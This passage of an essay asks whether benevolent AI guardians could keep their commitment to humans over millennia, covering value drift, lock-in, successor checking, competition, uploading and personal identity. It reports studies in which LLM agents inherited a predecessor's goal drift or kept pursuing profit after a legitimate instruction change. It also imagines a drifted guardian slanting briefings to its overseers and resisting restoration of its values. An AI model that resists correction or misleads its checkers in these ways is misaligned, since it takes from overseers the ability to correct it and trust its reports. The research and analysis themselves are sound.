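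How designers specify a goal also matters. Omohundro notes that a chess robot whose goal is to maximize its internal count of wins can raise the count without winning games. Similarly, a guardian whose goal was a high reading on a gauge of human welfare could raise the reading without improving anyone's welfare.

### Drift that looks like learning

Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what those values are. A guardian that wants people to "fare well" would have the same difficulty. It might begin by treating disease as the main harm. After a century it might also count grief, then boredom, then the frustration of wanting things one can't have, and start treating people for having those desires. The guardian has a strong motive to resist any change in its goal, but at each step it believes it has only come to understand welfare better.

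Some of these revisions might be real improvements, which makes the problem harder. Suppose digital minds outnumber humans by a million to one, and the guardian concludes, after honest reflection, that each one matters as much as a human. Humans then receive about a millionth of its concern. Many moral philosophers would call this progress, and a guardian that wants to be good, rather than only good to humans, has a reason to accept the revision.

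A guardian with a precise goal and no wish to revise it could still make mistakes when building a successor. Omohundro warns that a modification that subtly changes a system's goals could make it behave badly, by its earlier standards, throughout its future, so he expects such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything. The goal-protection argument explains why a guardian would try to avoid such mistakes, but whether it could succeed every time for thousands of years is an engineering question.

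### Copies, votes and old versions

In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make the strongest claim that values can stay fixed. They argue that artificial general intelligence would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values perfectly, and would allow institutions to pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This would be an extreme case of lock-in, the fixing of values or institutions firmly enough to last a very long time. According to *What is lock in*, Riedel considers values locked in when a single agency stands at the top of the world order and its values don't change.

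Human institutions lose their founders' values partly because founders die and leave only documents, which later members reinterpret. A digital mind can copy itself exactly, so people or guardians in the year 9000 could start up a copy from 2100 and ask it what it had meant.

Stored copies decay, but error correction can repair them. The simplest kind keeps several copies of each bit, compares them regularly and resets any that disagree with the majority. Suppose a guardian's mind takes up a trillion bits, the system compares its copies every day, and each copied bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between comparisons. With five copies, about 37 bits would go wrong over ten thousand years. With seven, the chance of even one wrong bit would be about one in 8,000. These figures assume that flips happen independently, which would not hold if a fire destroyed every copy at once. Keeping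 the copies on different continents or planets reduces that risk.

Exact storage keeps a whole mind unchanged, but a working guardian has to learn. In today's neural networks the same billions of numbers hold both knowledge and values, so designers have no separate file of values to lock while the rest of the system changes. Finnveden and colleagues suggest using earlier versions as checks. A stored original could examine what its successors propose, and the institution could discard any successor that the original rejected and start again.

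A version of the guardian stored for three thousand years would know nothing about the world it was judging, so somebody would have to brief it. If the current guardian chose what to include and had drifted, it could make the drift look reasonable without lying. An older version is less likely to share the latest errors, but it depends more on the briefing.

### A thousand successions

Small chances of failure add up over a long line of guardians. If each succession keeps the commitment to humans with probability 0.999, and nothing restores the commitment once it is gone, then a line of 1,000 successions keeps it with this probability:

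0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If each succession has a 0.9999 chance of preserving the guardians' values, the chance that those values survive 1,000 successions is about 0.90. Raising that to 99 per cent would require a failure rate of no more than about one in 100,000 per succession. If guardians replaced themselves every ten years, 1,000 successions would take ten thousand years. At one succession a year, they would take only a thousand years, and developers now replace their leading AI models within months.

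Checking each new guardian can improve the odds considerably. Suppose one new guardian in a thousand has a flaw that would end its commitment to humans, a checker detects 90 per cent of these flaws, and the old guardian rebuilds any successor that fails the check. The table shows the chance that the commitment lasts through all 1,000 successions.

| Checkers | Misses independent | Half of misses shared | All misses shared |
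|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| One | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Two | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| Three | 99.9% | 95% | 90% |

In the middle column, every checker misses the same 5 per cent of flaws and makes its other mistakes independently, so any checkers beyond the second add almost nothing. Over 10,000 successions the gap widens, with three independent checkers at 99 per cent and three that share half their misses at about 61 per cent.

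The AIs that check guardians would probably miss many of the same flaws. Copies of one original have the same blind spots, and checkers that learn from the same records may later acquire the same mistakes. Human wards have different blind spots. In the middle column, adding a fourth AI checker leaves the share of flaws caught at 95 per cent, but adding wards who could spot half of all flaws, including half of those the AIs overlook, would raise it to about 97.5 per cent. Wards would therefore be worth consulting even if they were far worse than the AI checkers at judging guardians.

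The calculation pessimistically assumes that a lost commitment never returns. A later guardian might notice the loss and restore an old version. But the goal-protection argument also applies to damaged goals, so a guardian that no longer cared about people would have as much reason to prevent a restoration as its predecessor had to prevent the damage. Another party with enough power would have to carry out the restoration.

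### When there are many guardians

With many guardians, the average guardian, weighted by wealth, could become less caring even if every one of them kept its values perfectly. In the earlier example, one guardian spent 5 per cent of its income on its wards and the other spent 1 per cent. After a thousand years, the second would be about 38 times as wealthy as the first. If 99 guardians of the first kind and one of the second start with equal wealth, the one that spends less on its wards will own about 28 per cent of their combined wealth after a thousand years and 94 per cent after two thousand.

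Bostrom described this danger in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), arguing that beings devoted purely to spreading could outcompete beings that also spend resources on what makes life worth living. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, applied similar reasoning to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Selection acts on AIs if they differ from one another, pass on their traits and spread at different rates because of those traits. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to create these conditions. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values might be at a disadvantage even after people had learned to give AIs whatever values they wanted. A summary of the talk uses the term "locust-like" for rivals that pursue growth and power for their own sake.

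The thousand-year figures exaggerate the danger in one respect. No economy could grow by nearly 10 per cent a year for a thousand years, and at a return of 1 per cent the same shift would take about nine times as long. Once growth stopped, guardians could gain only by taking resources from each other. The amount of selection would then depend on war, and a guardian that could easily defend its resources wouldn't need to match its rivals' growth. A reader who replied to Carlsmith's talk estimated that doing nothing about locust-like rivals would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation, but thought serious countermeasures would be necessary if defenders in space lacked a strong advantage.

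Patient guardians can also keep up by investing nearly everything now and being generous later, since a guardian that cares about people can use the same growth strategy as one that doesn't. In the example, if each guardian kept its spending at the first year's amount instead of a fixed share of its income, the kinder one would never fall more than about 4 per cent behind. This works because a fixed number of people with fixed needs become a tiny expense for a growing guardian, but it also means that people's share of the economy shrinks towards nothing, as in gradual disempowerment. The guardian must also still want to be generous after a thousand years of thrift, so this strategy protects caring values from selection only if those values are already stable.

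Having a single guardian with no rivals would remove competition between guardians. A binding agreement that each guardian devote a minimum of resources to its wards could do the same. Bostrom's work on goals suggests how guardians might enforce such an agreement. Agents that can change their own goals openly could make keeping the agreement a final goal and let the others verify the change. But bargaining can also erode values. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) points out that a system defeated in war would rather accept changes that preserve some of its goals than be destroyed. A guardian that lost a conflict might agree to care about its wards half as much, and that care could halve again after another defeat.

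### What happens in long-running AI agents

Researchers have begun to measure whether AI agents keep to their goals during long tasks. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told AI models to maximise the profit of a simulated investment fund, while under pressure from messages and news to favour stocks with low emissions. They scored drift from 0 (all the money in stocks that fit the goal) to 1 (all of it in the others). Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, drifted, while the newer models, including GPT-5.1 and versions of Claude, Gemini and Qwen, stayed almost exactly at 0.

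Several newer models that had resisted the pressure perfectly when they started from scratch adopted some of GPT-4o-mini's drift when they took over from it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In another version, the fund's goal was to cut emissions for the first 32 steps and to maximise profit after that. Most newer models that took over after the switch recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the green stocks their predecessor had bought. A new guardian might likewise make good decisions of its own but leave a bad institution in place because it was already there.

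This is the best evidence so far that errors in a line of AIs can be correlated, since a model that read its predecessor's record could take on its predecessor's mistake. But the effect varied a great deal between models, and a hospital simulation showed that it also depended heavily on the setting. The models were also following goals given in a prompt, whereas a guardian's concern for people would presumably come from its training and be harder to dislodge.

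*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can lose its goal. In commitment drift, the goal disappears from the material the agent is working with. In binding drift, the goal is still there, but the agent loses track of which object it is about. Binding drift would be harder to notice in a guardian, because the guardian could still say it was protecting humanity after it had begun to apply the word "humanity" to something else. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that goal drift is hard to catch as it happens, because it emerges gradually from actions that each seem plausible. Checking only the final result may reveal the drift too late, after the agent has done a lot of work in the wrong direction.

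AIs that rewrite their own instructions come closer to the case of a guardian building its successors. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports 54 experiments in which six models did this repeatedly. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared early in most runs of every model and lasted, in some cases through more than 100 modifications. No model came to endorse deception or harm, even with complete freedom. This is mildly encouraging, but the study recorded the models' stated values, not their behavior. Part of the stability may also be because the modifications changed little. GPT-4o kept the same vocabulary through more than 100 rounds, and a blind judge couldn't tell the changed versions from the previous ones.

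In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), agents started with different values and could revise them while working on programming problems. The spread of average scores across the value sets was about a third as large as with fixed values. In a preliminary reading, the revised value statements also became longer and more specific to the task. Guardians who revised their values as they worked might end up with values that suit the work better and humanity less well, though programming tasks are a poor model of looking after people.

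None of these experiments could detect failures as rare as those in the succession arithmetic. If each of the 54 self-modification runs counts as one succession, even 54 runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of about 5 per cent, and at that rate a line of 1,000 successions would almost certainly fail. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one succession in 10,000 fails would take about 30,000 successions without a failure, under conditions like those a real guardian would face.

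### When the values contain a mistake

Whatever keeps a guardian's values from getting worse can also keep them from improving. If well-meaning Europeans had built a guardian in 1700 whose values never changed, it would probably still be enforcing their views on slavery and the place of women, and it would sincerely believe this was good for everyone. People today have no reason to assume that theirs is the first age without such errors.

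In Menon and colleagues' hospital simulation, agents had instructions to put insured patients first, even though patients in critical condition could die while they waited. The researchers counted a shift towards treating the sickest first as goal drift and scored it badly, but most people would call it an improvement. In another test, the researchers changed an agent's instructions halfway through, from maximising profit to cutting emissions. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, so an AI can resist legitimate correction as well as pressure to drift.

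Whether lock-in is better than continued revision depends on how often revisions help. If a guardian with a 70 per cent chance of having sound values locks them in, the chance is still 70 per cent after ten thousand years. If it instead keeps revising them, and each revision has a 2 per cent chance of correcting unsound values and a 0.1 per cent chance of spoiling sound ones, the chance eventually settles at about 95 per cent. If the two rates are swapped, it settles at about 5 per cent.

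Nobody knows these rates, and the guardian would have to estimate them using the values in question. A guardian with a mistaken view of welfare would see correcting that view as corruption. It would also be most tempted to lock in its values when all seemed well. *Weak point in most important century lock in*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that as control over the world increases and less remains to improve, some government may prefer to keep things as they are.

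A guardian could lock in only a few commitments, such as never letting humanity die out, and leave everything else open to revision. These commitments would protect people from the worst errors in the revisions, and a short list would leave less room for mistakes. But somebody would still have to decide what words like "humanity" and "die out" covered after people had changed.

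## Would enhancement and uploading leave any humans to guard?

A guardian could keep its values intact for ten thousand years and still run out of people to guard, even if nobody died early. People might ask for sharper memories, then for much longer lives, then for minds that run on computers, and a kind guardian would find each request hard to refuse. We can ask how many people would remain unaltered, with roughly the bodies and minds that humans have now, without settling whether the altered ones would still be human.

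### How free choice could empty the population

If 1 per cent of unaltered people change in each generation, none change back, and births only replace deaths, a fraction 0.99ⁿ remain unaltered after n generations. About half remain after 70 generations, or some 2,000 years. The loss would be hard to notice at the time, since only five people in a village of 500 would change in a generation. At 10 per cent, more than half would have changed within seven generations.

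Few enhanced people are likely to reverse their enhancements. A woman who doubled her memory at thirty would have to give up much of what she had learned since, and she would decide with the mind she had come to prefer. Children who inherit their parents' alterations would never have known anything else. Uploading may be irreversible, because the economist Robin Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brains they copy (*The Age of Em*, 2016).

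The 1 per cent might not stay at 1 per cent, because people who had changed would set the standard for everyone else. Imagine a twelve-year-old girl, the only pupil in her class without perfect recall. Her teacher no longer repeats anything, and her friends' jokes refer to conversations she has forgotten. Nobody forces her parents to alter her, but they now have a reason to do it that they didn't have when she was born. Hanson also expects that the first people scanned and the first cities to host uploads will gain advantages over the rest. A guardian could remove the financial part of this pressure by paying everyone an income, but families like the girl's would still face the social part.

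The table shows the unaltered share of the population under four sets of invented rates. In each case, both groups have just enough children to replace themselves, and children start out in the same condition as their parents.

| Assumption about each generation | After 25 generations | After 70 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% change, none return | 78% | 49% | 13% |
| The same, but the rate rises as more people change | 44% | 0.4% | almost none |
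| Half of families never change, 2% of the others do | 80% | 62% | 51% |
| 1% change, 10% of the changed return | 91% | 91% | 91% |

In the second row, the rate is 1 per cent plus a tenth of the share of people who have already changed, so it reaches 6 per cent when half have changed. With this rising rate, fewer than ten people out of eight billion remain unaltered after 200 generations.

The third row gives the best reason to doubt that everyone would freely choose to leave. If reluctance runs in families, the willing leave first and the remaining population becomes harder to tempt. A commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* explained the Culture's survival this way, arguing that citizens who disagree with its human way of life leave before they can influence the others. But for thousands of years, the reluctant families would have to resist the kind of pressure the girl's parents felt.

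Unaltered people could also maintain their numbers by having slightly more children. To make up for a loss of 1 per cent a generation, each woman would need about 2.12 children instead of the usual replacement rate of 2.1. Their share of the population could still collapse if changed people multiplied faster. Suppose the unaltered population holds steady at eight billion while the changed population doubles every generation. Unaltered people would be about one person in 11 after ten generations and one in 10,600 after twenty. They would not be in danger of dying out, but they would lose every vote on which the two groups disagreed.

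### Why uploads would multiply fastest

Hanson's book is about "ems", short for brain emulations. An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain that responds to the world much as that person would. Parents need about two decades to raise a working adult, but anyone with spare hardware could copy an em, along with its memories and professional skills.

Hanson's essay *Brain emulation economies* (2015) explains how this would affect growth. Firms can now build machines faster than society can produce skilled people to run them, so each extra machine adds less than the one before, and growth depends on better technology. Once factories could make workers as fast as machines, this limit would not apply while raw materials lasted. Hanson thinks the economy might then double every month or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now.

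A critique at Econlib (2016) replies that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, which Hanson doesn't have. He bases his estimate on how quickly factories can duplicate their own mass and on the enormous increases in growth that followed farming and then industry, but two past transitions are thin evidence for a third. Unaltered people could still become a minority even if Hanson is badly wrong about the speed. A single upload would need 33 doublings to reach eight billion, which would take less than three years at one doubling a month and about five centuries at one every fifteen years.

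Uploads would also compete with everyone else for work. Hanson expects competition between copies to push wages down close to the cost of the hardware they run on. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* describes a similar danger if AI workers multiply much faster than railways and other physical capital. Unaltered people could not live on such wages. Hanson thinks they would retire comfortably on their investments, growing richer even as their share of the world's wealth fell. He compares them to today's pensioners, who are rarely robbed or killed even though they no longer work. A guardian could make their retirement much safer by guaranteeing their property.

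Guaranteeing unaltered people's influence would be harder. If each upload had one vote, a candidate could win an election by making copies of a supporter. Hanson suggests that uploads might weight votes by how fast each mind runs, but he expects a typical upload to run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain. Under that rule, an unaltered person would have about a thousandth of a typical upload's vote.

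The uploads would also represent humanity unevenly. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of the thousand most productive people, since an employer who can hire any number of copies of the best lawyer has little use for other lawyers. A society of trillions could therefore consist largely of copies of about a thousand people.

Hanson notes that strong worldwide coordination could limit copying, but thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage. A guardian with final control might manage it, and could let anyone upload while allowing only one running copy of each person. This limit would remove the fastest source of growth without forbidding anyone to change, but the guardian would have to monitor every computer powerful enough to run a mind.

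### People who decline a richer way of life

The Amish, a group of Christian communities in North America, live beside a richer society and turn down much of what it offers. Most use horses and buggies instead of owning cars, and they reject television and personal computers. *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), from Elizabethtown College's Young Center for Anabaptist and Pietist Studies, estimates that there were 421,200 Amish in June 2026, 32 per cent more than in 2017. Their numbers double about every twenty years. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of young people join the church. The Amish had 200 congregations in 1951 and have over 3,000 now, according to the college's *Population Growth*.

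Almost all of this growth comes from within. In an interview published by Penn State, the demographer Cory Anderson said he and his colleagues had found only 154 people who joined over the past 70 or 80 years. Far more people leave the community than join it, just as far more people go from unenhanced to enhanced than the reverse.

A retention rate of at least 85 per cent means that up to 15 per cent leave in each generation, fifteen times the rate in the first example. If the Amish had only enough children to replace their dead, a 15 per cent loss would halve their numbers in just over four generations. They grow because, on Anderson's figures, the average Amish woman has 6.1 children, compared with 1.5 for American women as a whole. With 85 per cent retention, they would need about 2.5 children per woman to keep their numbers steady, and at the national average they would shrink by roughly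 40 per cent a generation.

The Amish are therefore good evidence that a distinct way of life can persist by choice when its followers have large families. Their growth can't continue forever, since at the present rate there would be eight billion Amish in about 285 years. If a guardian eventually had to limit births, large families would no longer make up for the people who leave. Unaltered people would then persist only if nearly all of them stayed or converts kept joining.

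Retention can improve, however. In one Ohio settlement, Greksa (2002) found that the share of adult children who left the church fell from about 30 per cent of those born in the late 1920s to 5 per cent of those born in the 1960s, even though most of the men there had left farming for wage work. The fall fits the idea that the people who remain grow more reluctant to leave, but doesn't prove it. Retention also varies between branches of the Amish. Amish America's *When do Amish get baptized?* puts it at 60 per cent for the New Order Amish in Holmes County, Ohio, and at least 95 per cent for the more conservative Andy Weaver Amish there.

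Communities like these don't leave the decision entirely to individuals. *You hold the whole world in your hand* (Nolt, 2015) explains that Amish churches see technology's main danger as its power to make people independent of one another. The churches often let members use something without owning it, so a man may hire a driver but not buy a car. Families also influence the decision. The Vindicator's *Amish youths rebel but return* describes one very strict sect in which the family of a young person who moves out still sets a place for them at every meal and leaves the chair empty. A guardian that wanted every choice to be free would have to decide whether this practice was affectionate or coercive.

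It would also have to provide what the rest of American society provides for the Amish. They forbid military service and self-defence, so they depend on others to keep them safe. Elizabethtown College's *Government* says they are exempt from Social Security taxes and have fared fairly well under a system that protects religious freedom, despite conflicts over matters such as child labour, zoning and photo identification. A 1972 Supreme Court ruling exempts them from schooling after the eighth grade (MercatorNet, *One group of Americans has the highest fertility in the world*). They buy modern tools and gas grills (Elizabethtown College, *Technology*), and many use modern medicine, including specialist clinics for inherited diseases (Elizabethtown College, *Health*). Their businesses sell to outsiders, and Marginal Revolution's *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (2018) argues that this trade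 exposes even Amish birth rates to shocks in the wider economy.

The Amish already live somewhat like wards. They run their own communities under a power they could not resist, and it mostly leaves them alone. Their example is encouraging about humanity's survival but less so about its role, because they generally avoid public office and have little say in how the country around them is run.

Unaltered people would also have to refuse much more than the Amish do. A young Amish woman gives up a car and a television, while an unaltered woman under a guardian might give up several centuries of life and the ability to follow what her enhanced sister is talking about. She could still consult an enhanced lawyer, as the Amish hire drivers, but she could not extend her own life by relying on someone else's enhancement.

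### The guardian's dilemma

In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* (1953), alien guardians called Overlords watch over humanity until its end. They stop humanity from destroying itself and otherwise let people run most of their own affairs. People enjoy a long golden age, prosperous but a little listless. More than a century later, children begin to develop strange mental powers, and their minds merge into one. No more human children are born, and many parents kill themselves. The transformed children destroy the Earth as they leave to join the Overmind, an intelligence the Overlords have served all along.

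In an essay on the novel, Samuelson (1973) notes that the Overlords repeatedly mislead people about their mission. They first say they have come to prevent humanity from destroying itself, and only later that the Overmind sent them to oversee humanity's transformation. Cox-Strong, in *Utopian Wasteland*, likewise reads the golden age as a façade that hides the planned end. The story is not a case of drift, because the guardians came for the change and nobody chooses it. But it does show how quickly a population can end when the change happens to children, even though the adults remain unaltered until they die. If a real guardian let parents alter their children before birth, any family's unaltered line could likewise end in a single generation, even if no adult in it ever changed.

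An honest guardian could tell people where their choices were leading, but it would still have to decide what to permit. If it forbade all enhancement, it would keep humanity at a stage of development that somebody else had picked. It would also have trouble separating enhancement from treatment. A drug that restores an old man's memory might enhance a young woman's, and few people would want the guardian to withhold it from him. Most importantly, a ban would help make guardianship permanent, because people could never catch up with their guardian. Enhancement might let them judge its work and eventually do without it. But if the guardian permits enhancement, the people who take over may not include anyone of the kind it set out to protect.

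In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky proposes a middle course between banning enhancement and leaving it unrestricted. He thinks people ought to grow into Minds themselves, at "some eudaimonic rate of intelligence increase", meaning a rate that is good for them. They would have time to live at each level before moving to the next, and they could decide later what sort of galaxy to create and whom to create to live in it. Gradual growth would also let a guardian hand over responsibilities as people became able to manage them.

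A reader objected that out of six billion people, at least one would want to become a Mind immediately. Even if the guardian held everyone to the rate of enhancement that was good for them, that rate would be extremely fast for somebody. That person would soon make everyone else's efforts superfluous, just as a machine would have done. Even small differences in rate would be enough, given time. If ability could be measured by one number, and two equally able people improved by 1 and 2 per cent a year, the second would be 2.7 times as able as the first after a century and about 138 times as able after five.

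The guardian could hold everyone to a similar pace, but the same reader thought it odd to restrict one person's intelligence because others weren't ready for anyone so smart. The restriction is less odd if a person's growth affects the people around them. Speed limits apply even to drivers who could safely go faster, because everyone shares the road. But some people will not want to change at all, and they will fall behind at any pace above zero.

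The guardian could also let the fastest grow as they like, provided they live somewhere else. This would meet Yudkowsky's complaint about sharing a playing field with greater minds. But it would keep the others safe only while the guardian remained stronger than those who had left. If one of them outgrew it, the guardian would lose final control, and those who stayed would depend on that person's goodwill instead.

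## When does a changed humanity count as a replaced one?

If nearly everyone under a guardian ended up enhanced or uploaded, humanity might have grown, or it might have died and been replaced. The answer depends partly on whether each person survives the change. If uploading kills people and leaves copies, a guardian that uploaded eight billion volunteers would have killed them all, even though it acted out of kindness and the copies would be grateful.

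### Does a person survive uploading?

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, asks whether an upload would be conscious and, if so, whether it would be the same person as before.

Some philosophers hold that only living tissue can be conscious. Others, including Chalmers, think that any material will do if its parts interact in the right way. To support this, Chalmers imagines replacing someone's neurons one at a time with devices that do exactly what the neurons did. The person behaves as before and says that nothing has changed. If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have ended it. If it faded gradually, the person could lose most of their colour vision and still sincerely report seeing normally. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that consciousness would most likely continue throughout.

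Whether the upload is the same person is a harder question. In scan-and-copy uploading, a machine reads the structure of Dave's brain and builds a working model of it in a computer. If the scan leaves Dave unharmed, a biological Dave and a digital Dave both exist, and it seems natural that the biological one keeps Dave's house and friends. If the digital Dave is only a copy while the original is alive, it is hard to see how destroying the original could turn the copy into Dave.

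Suppose that surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with silicon that does the same job. After 100 months, nothing biological is left. No single operation seems to kill him, and if none does, he is still alive at the end. The surgeons could also make all the replacements in a day or a minute. In the extreme case, they would replace the whole brain at once, which is very close to scanning and copying it.

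These two arguments lead to opposite conclusions about scan-and-copy. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive it, though he would hesitate to try it himself. He is reasonably confident that they could survive gradual replacement. Philosophers are divided on teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that Chalmers cites, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31 per cent that the traveller dies.

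In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber gives a reason why the pace of change could matter. Ordinary objects last partly because their earlier states cause their later ones, and a new part contributes to this only after it has worked alongside the old parts for a while. Weber imagines an object with 100 parts, in which each new part takes three units of time to settle in. If one part changes per unit of time, 97 are settled at any moment. If ten change per unit, 70 are settled, and if all of them change at once, none are. A brain might therefore survive slow replacement but not sudden replacement. Wiley and Koene think that pace can't matter, because any line between slow enough and too fast would be arbitrary. Weber replies that the line is also blurred for ships and trees, which survive a gradual change of parts but not a complete and sudden one.

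Asking the uploads would not settle the matter, because a copy with all of Dave's memories will say that it is Dave whether or not he survived. Chalmers expects that people with partly uploaded friends will come to find doubts about gradual uploading faintly ridiculous. They might well become as confident about scan-and-copy, with less reason. A cautious guardian would offer only gradual uploading, because with scan-and-copy humanity could go extinct while every copy reported that it had survived.

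### If identity is not what matters

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people worry about the wrong thing here. He imagined operations that replace between 1 and 100 per cent of someone's cells with exact duplicates. The patient clearly survives the smallest replacement, but many people would say that only a replica wakes up after a complete one. If every case in between must have a definite answer, then at some point a few extra cells make the difference between life and death, and nobody could ever discover where that point is.

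In *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, Parfit imagines surgeons replacing anywhere from a few of a person's cells to all of them, and concludes that in the middle of this range, whether the same person wakes up is an empty question. Someone who knows how many cells the surgeons replaced, and that the person who wakes up has all the old memories and habits, already knows everything that happened. Parfit compares this to a club that stops meeting and restarts years later with different founders but the same name and rules. People can call it the same club or a new one without disagreeing about any fact. He applies this to ordinary life too, writing that "Ordinary survival is about as bad as being destroyed and having a Replica."

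In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit imagines that he is partly paralysed and his twin brother is dying of a brain disease. Surgeons could attach Parfit's head to his brother's healthy body. Anyone who thinks that a person is a body must say that Parfit would die and that his brother would wake up believing himself to be Parfit. But this "death" would only mean getting a new body below the neck, which doesn't seem very important in itself. Parfit thinks he should accept the operation. What matters is mostly psychological connection, such as memory and lasting intentions, and this comes in degrees.

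Parfit says much the same about nations. Once historians know what large numbers of people did and said, there is no further fact about whether a nation survived. If humanity is similar, then asking whether a changed population is "still humanity" may sometimes be a question about how to use a word. But Parfit didn't think all such questions were verbal. If a strange creature wriggles after an injury, it may be in great pain or it may feel nothing, and these are different possibilities however people describe them. Likewise, whether humanity's descendants feel anything doesn't depend on whether we call them human.

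### What people might lose by becoming more than human

In *Humanity's End*, Agar (2010) argues that people have strong reason to remain human. He opposes radical enhancement, which would raise abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans. He thinks the value of some experiences depends on the species of the one who has them. Radical enhancement could therefore take away things people rightly value as humans and give them goods that are valuable to a different kind of being.

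Two women have been friends for forty years when one of them uploads, and her mind now runs a thousand times as fast. When her friend takes three seconds to finish a sentence, she waits for what feels like fifty minutes. She may soon make faster friends and think them better company, though before the change she wanted this friend rather than faster ones.

The publisher's summary of Agar adds that the most dramatic ways of improving minds could kill people, that very long lives could lose experiences of great value, and that enhanced people could tyrannise the rest. A guardian could prevent the tyranny, but its kindness couldn't remove the other two dangers.

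Bostrom, one of the writers Agar answers, holds that becoming posthuman can be good for the person who becomes it. Growing up gives this some support. A six-year-old who loves hide-and-seek would be dismayed to learn that at thirty she will prefer to sit and talk. If her preferences at six had determined how she lived at thirty, she would have missed most of what makes her adult life good. However, the adults around her already lead the kind of life she will grow into and can tell her about it, while the first posthumans would have no one to do this for them, except perhaps the guardian.

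Agar and Bostrom judge the change by different standards. Agar uses the values people have now, much as Omohundro's book-loving agent uses its current love of books to judge a proposal to make it burn them. But valuing something as a human doesn't by itself oblige someone to remain human. Bostrom gives more weight to how life would seem after the change. That isn't a safe guide either, because the change itself can produce the approval, as it did when Peer rewired himself to love woodwork and was pleased with the result.

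Agar's argument against radical enhancement gives less protection against drift than it seems to. A long series of modest improvements could add up to a radical one without anyone along the way choosing anything he opposes.

### The aliens who know better

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a case close to benevolent guardianship in "The Human Prejudice". Aliens who are wiser and morally better than humans conclude that the universe would be better off without human prejudices, or without humans. In the gentler version, the aliens would painlessly remove the prejudices, along with as many cultural peculiarities as necessary. Grau (2016) defends Williams's view that people could rightly resist in *A Sensible Speciesism?*.

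Some philosophers regard special concern for humans as speciesism, a prejudice like racism, and think that what should count is a property such as rationality or the capacity to suffer. Williams replied that rationality has no more absolute importance than humans do, and that people value both from a human point of view. They can favour humans without believing that humans matter absolutely, because it is enough that "human beings matter more to us". Someone who thinks that only superior properties count may have to side against humans with aliens who have more of them.

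Williams compared the resisters to a people whom a stronger group wants to dominate or absorb. They can defend their way of life out of loyalty, without claiming it is the best in the world. He thought that loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea of the same kind, and that people already use it. In one of his examples, described in the course notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, rescuers who hear that a human is trapped in a burning building will set out for that reason alone. The notes also raise the difficulty of telling acceptable loyalties from unacceptable ones. Williams knew that people had used group loyalty to excuse lies and violence, and he didn't claim it was beyond criticism.

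The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that species membership is arbitrary, since it depends on chromosomes or on who can interbreed with whom, and he sees no moral importance in either. If half of all people turned out to be made of silicon, he suggests, the others would hardly mind. Grau answers that Williams meant the everyday idea of a human being, not the biologist's, and that the silicon people would count as human in that sense. This is a good reply, but it weakens loyalty to humanity as an objection to uploading. If silicon people who marry, gossip and bury their dead are human, uploads who do the same might be too.

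Savulescu's objection, which resembles Parfit's argument about the new body, is that being human consists only in certain biological facts that don't matter in themselves, so being human doesn't matter. The philosopher Mark Johnston replied to Parfit that minor facts can matter because of what they add up to. Parfit tested this idea on the case of a patient who will never regain consciousness but whose heart still beats. He thought it irrational to care about the heartbeat merely because it makes the word "alive" correct. People who disagree with him about the patient may find Williams's view easier to accept.

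Savulescu thinks that if the aliens came to kill people, self-interest could justify fighting back even where morality did not. Grau objects that this misses Williams's question, which was whether resistance could be *morally* right. Savulescu also allows that there might be reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line". A benevolent guardian would be more likely to reform people than to kill them, and Savulescu says little against the gentler version of the case, in which the aliens do only that.

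Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, accepts the conclusion that Williams meant as a warning. He holds that if a fair-minded, well-informed judge found that removing humanity was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, people should side with what is right instead of with their own tribe. He thinks it far-fetched that a judge would ever find this. Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, counts Singer among the critics who have misunderstood Williams's essay. Even on Singer's terms, a powerful guardian could hardly justify removing humanity, because it would nearly always have an alternative. It could much more easily justify painlessly reforming people's characters.

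Williams also doubted that anyone should take moral guidance from a perfectly impartial observer. A being that took on all the suffering in the world, he argued, would find it unbearable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu reply that it would also take happiness into account. Grau doubts that the happiness would console it much. A guardian with equal concern for everyone would be the nearest thing to such an observer. But Williams's conclusion assumes that the observer would react as a person would, and a guardian might weigh suffering without being tormented by it.

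Williams's defence of resistance works less well against drift. According to Grau, Williams held that people have a reason to do something only if they could reach it by sound reasoning from their existing motives. The aliens in his story confront people who still care about human life. Under a slow drift, wards might lose that attachment over forty generations, and on Williams's account their descendants might then have no reason to resist. A language can die out in this way when the grandparents speak it, the parents only understand it, and the children know a few words and don't feel that they have lost anything.

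### Worthy heirs

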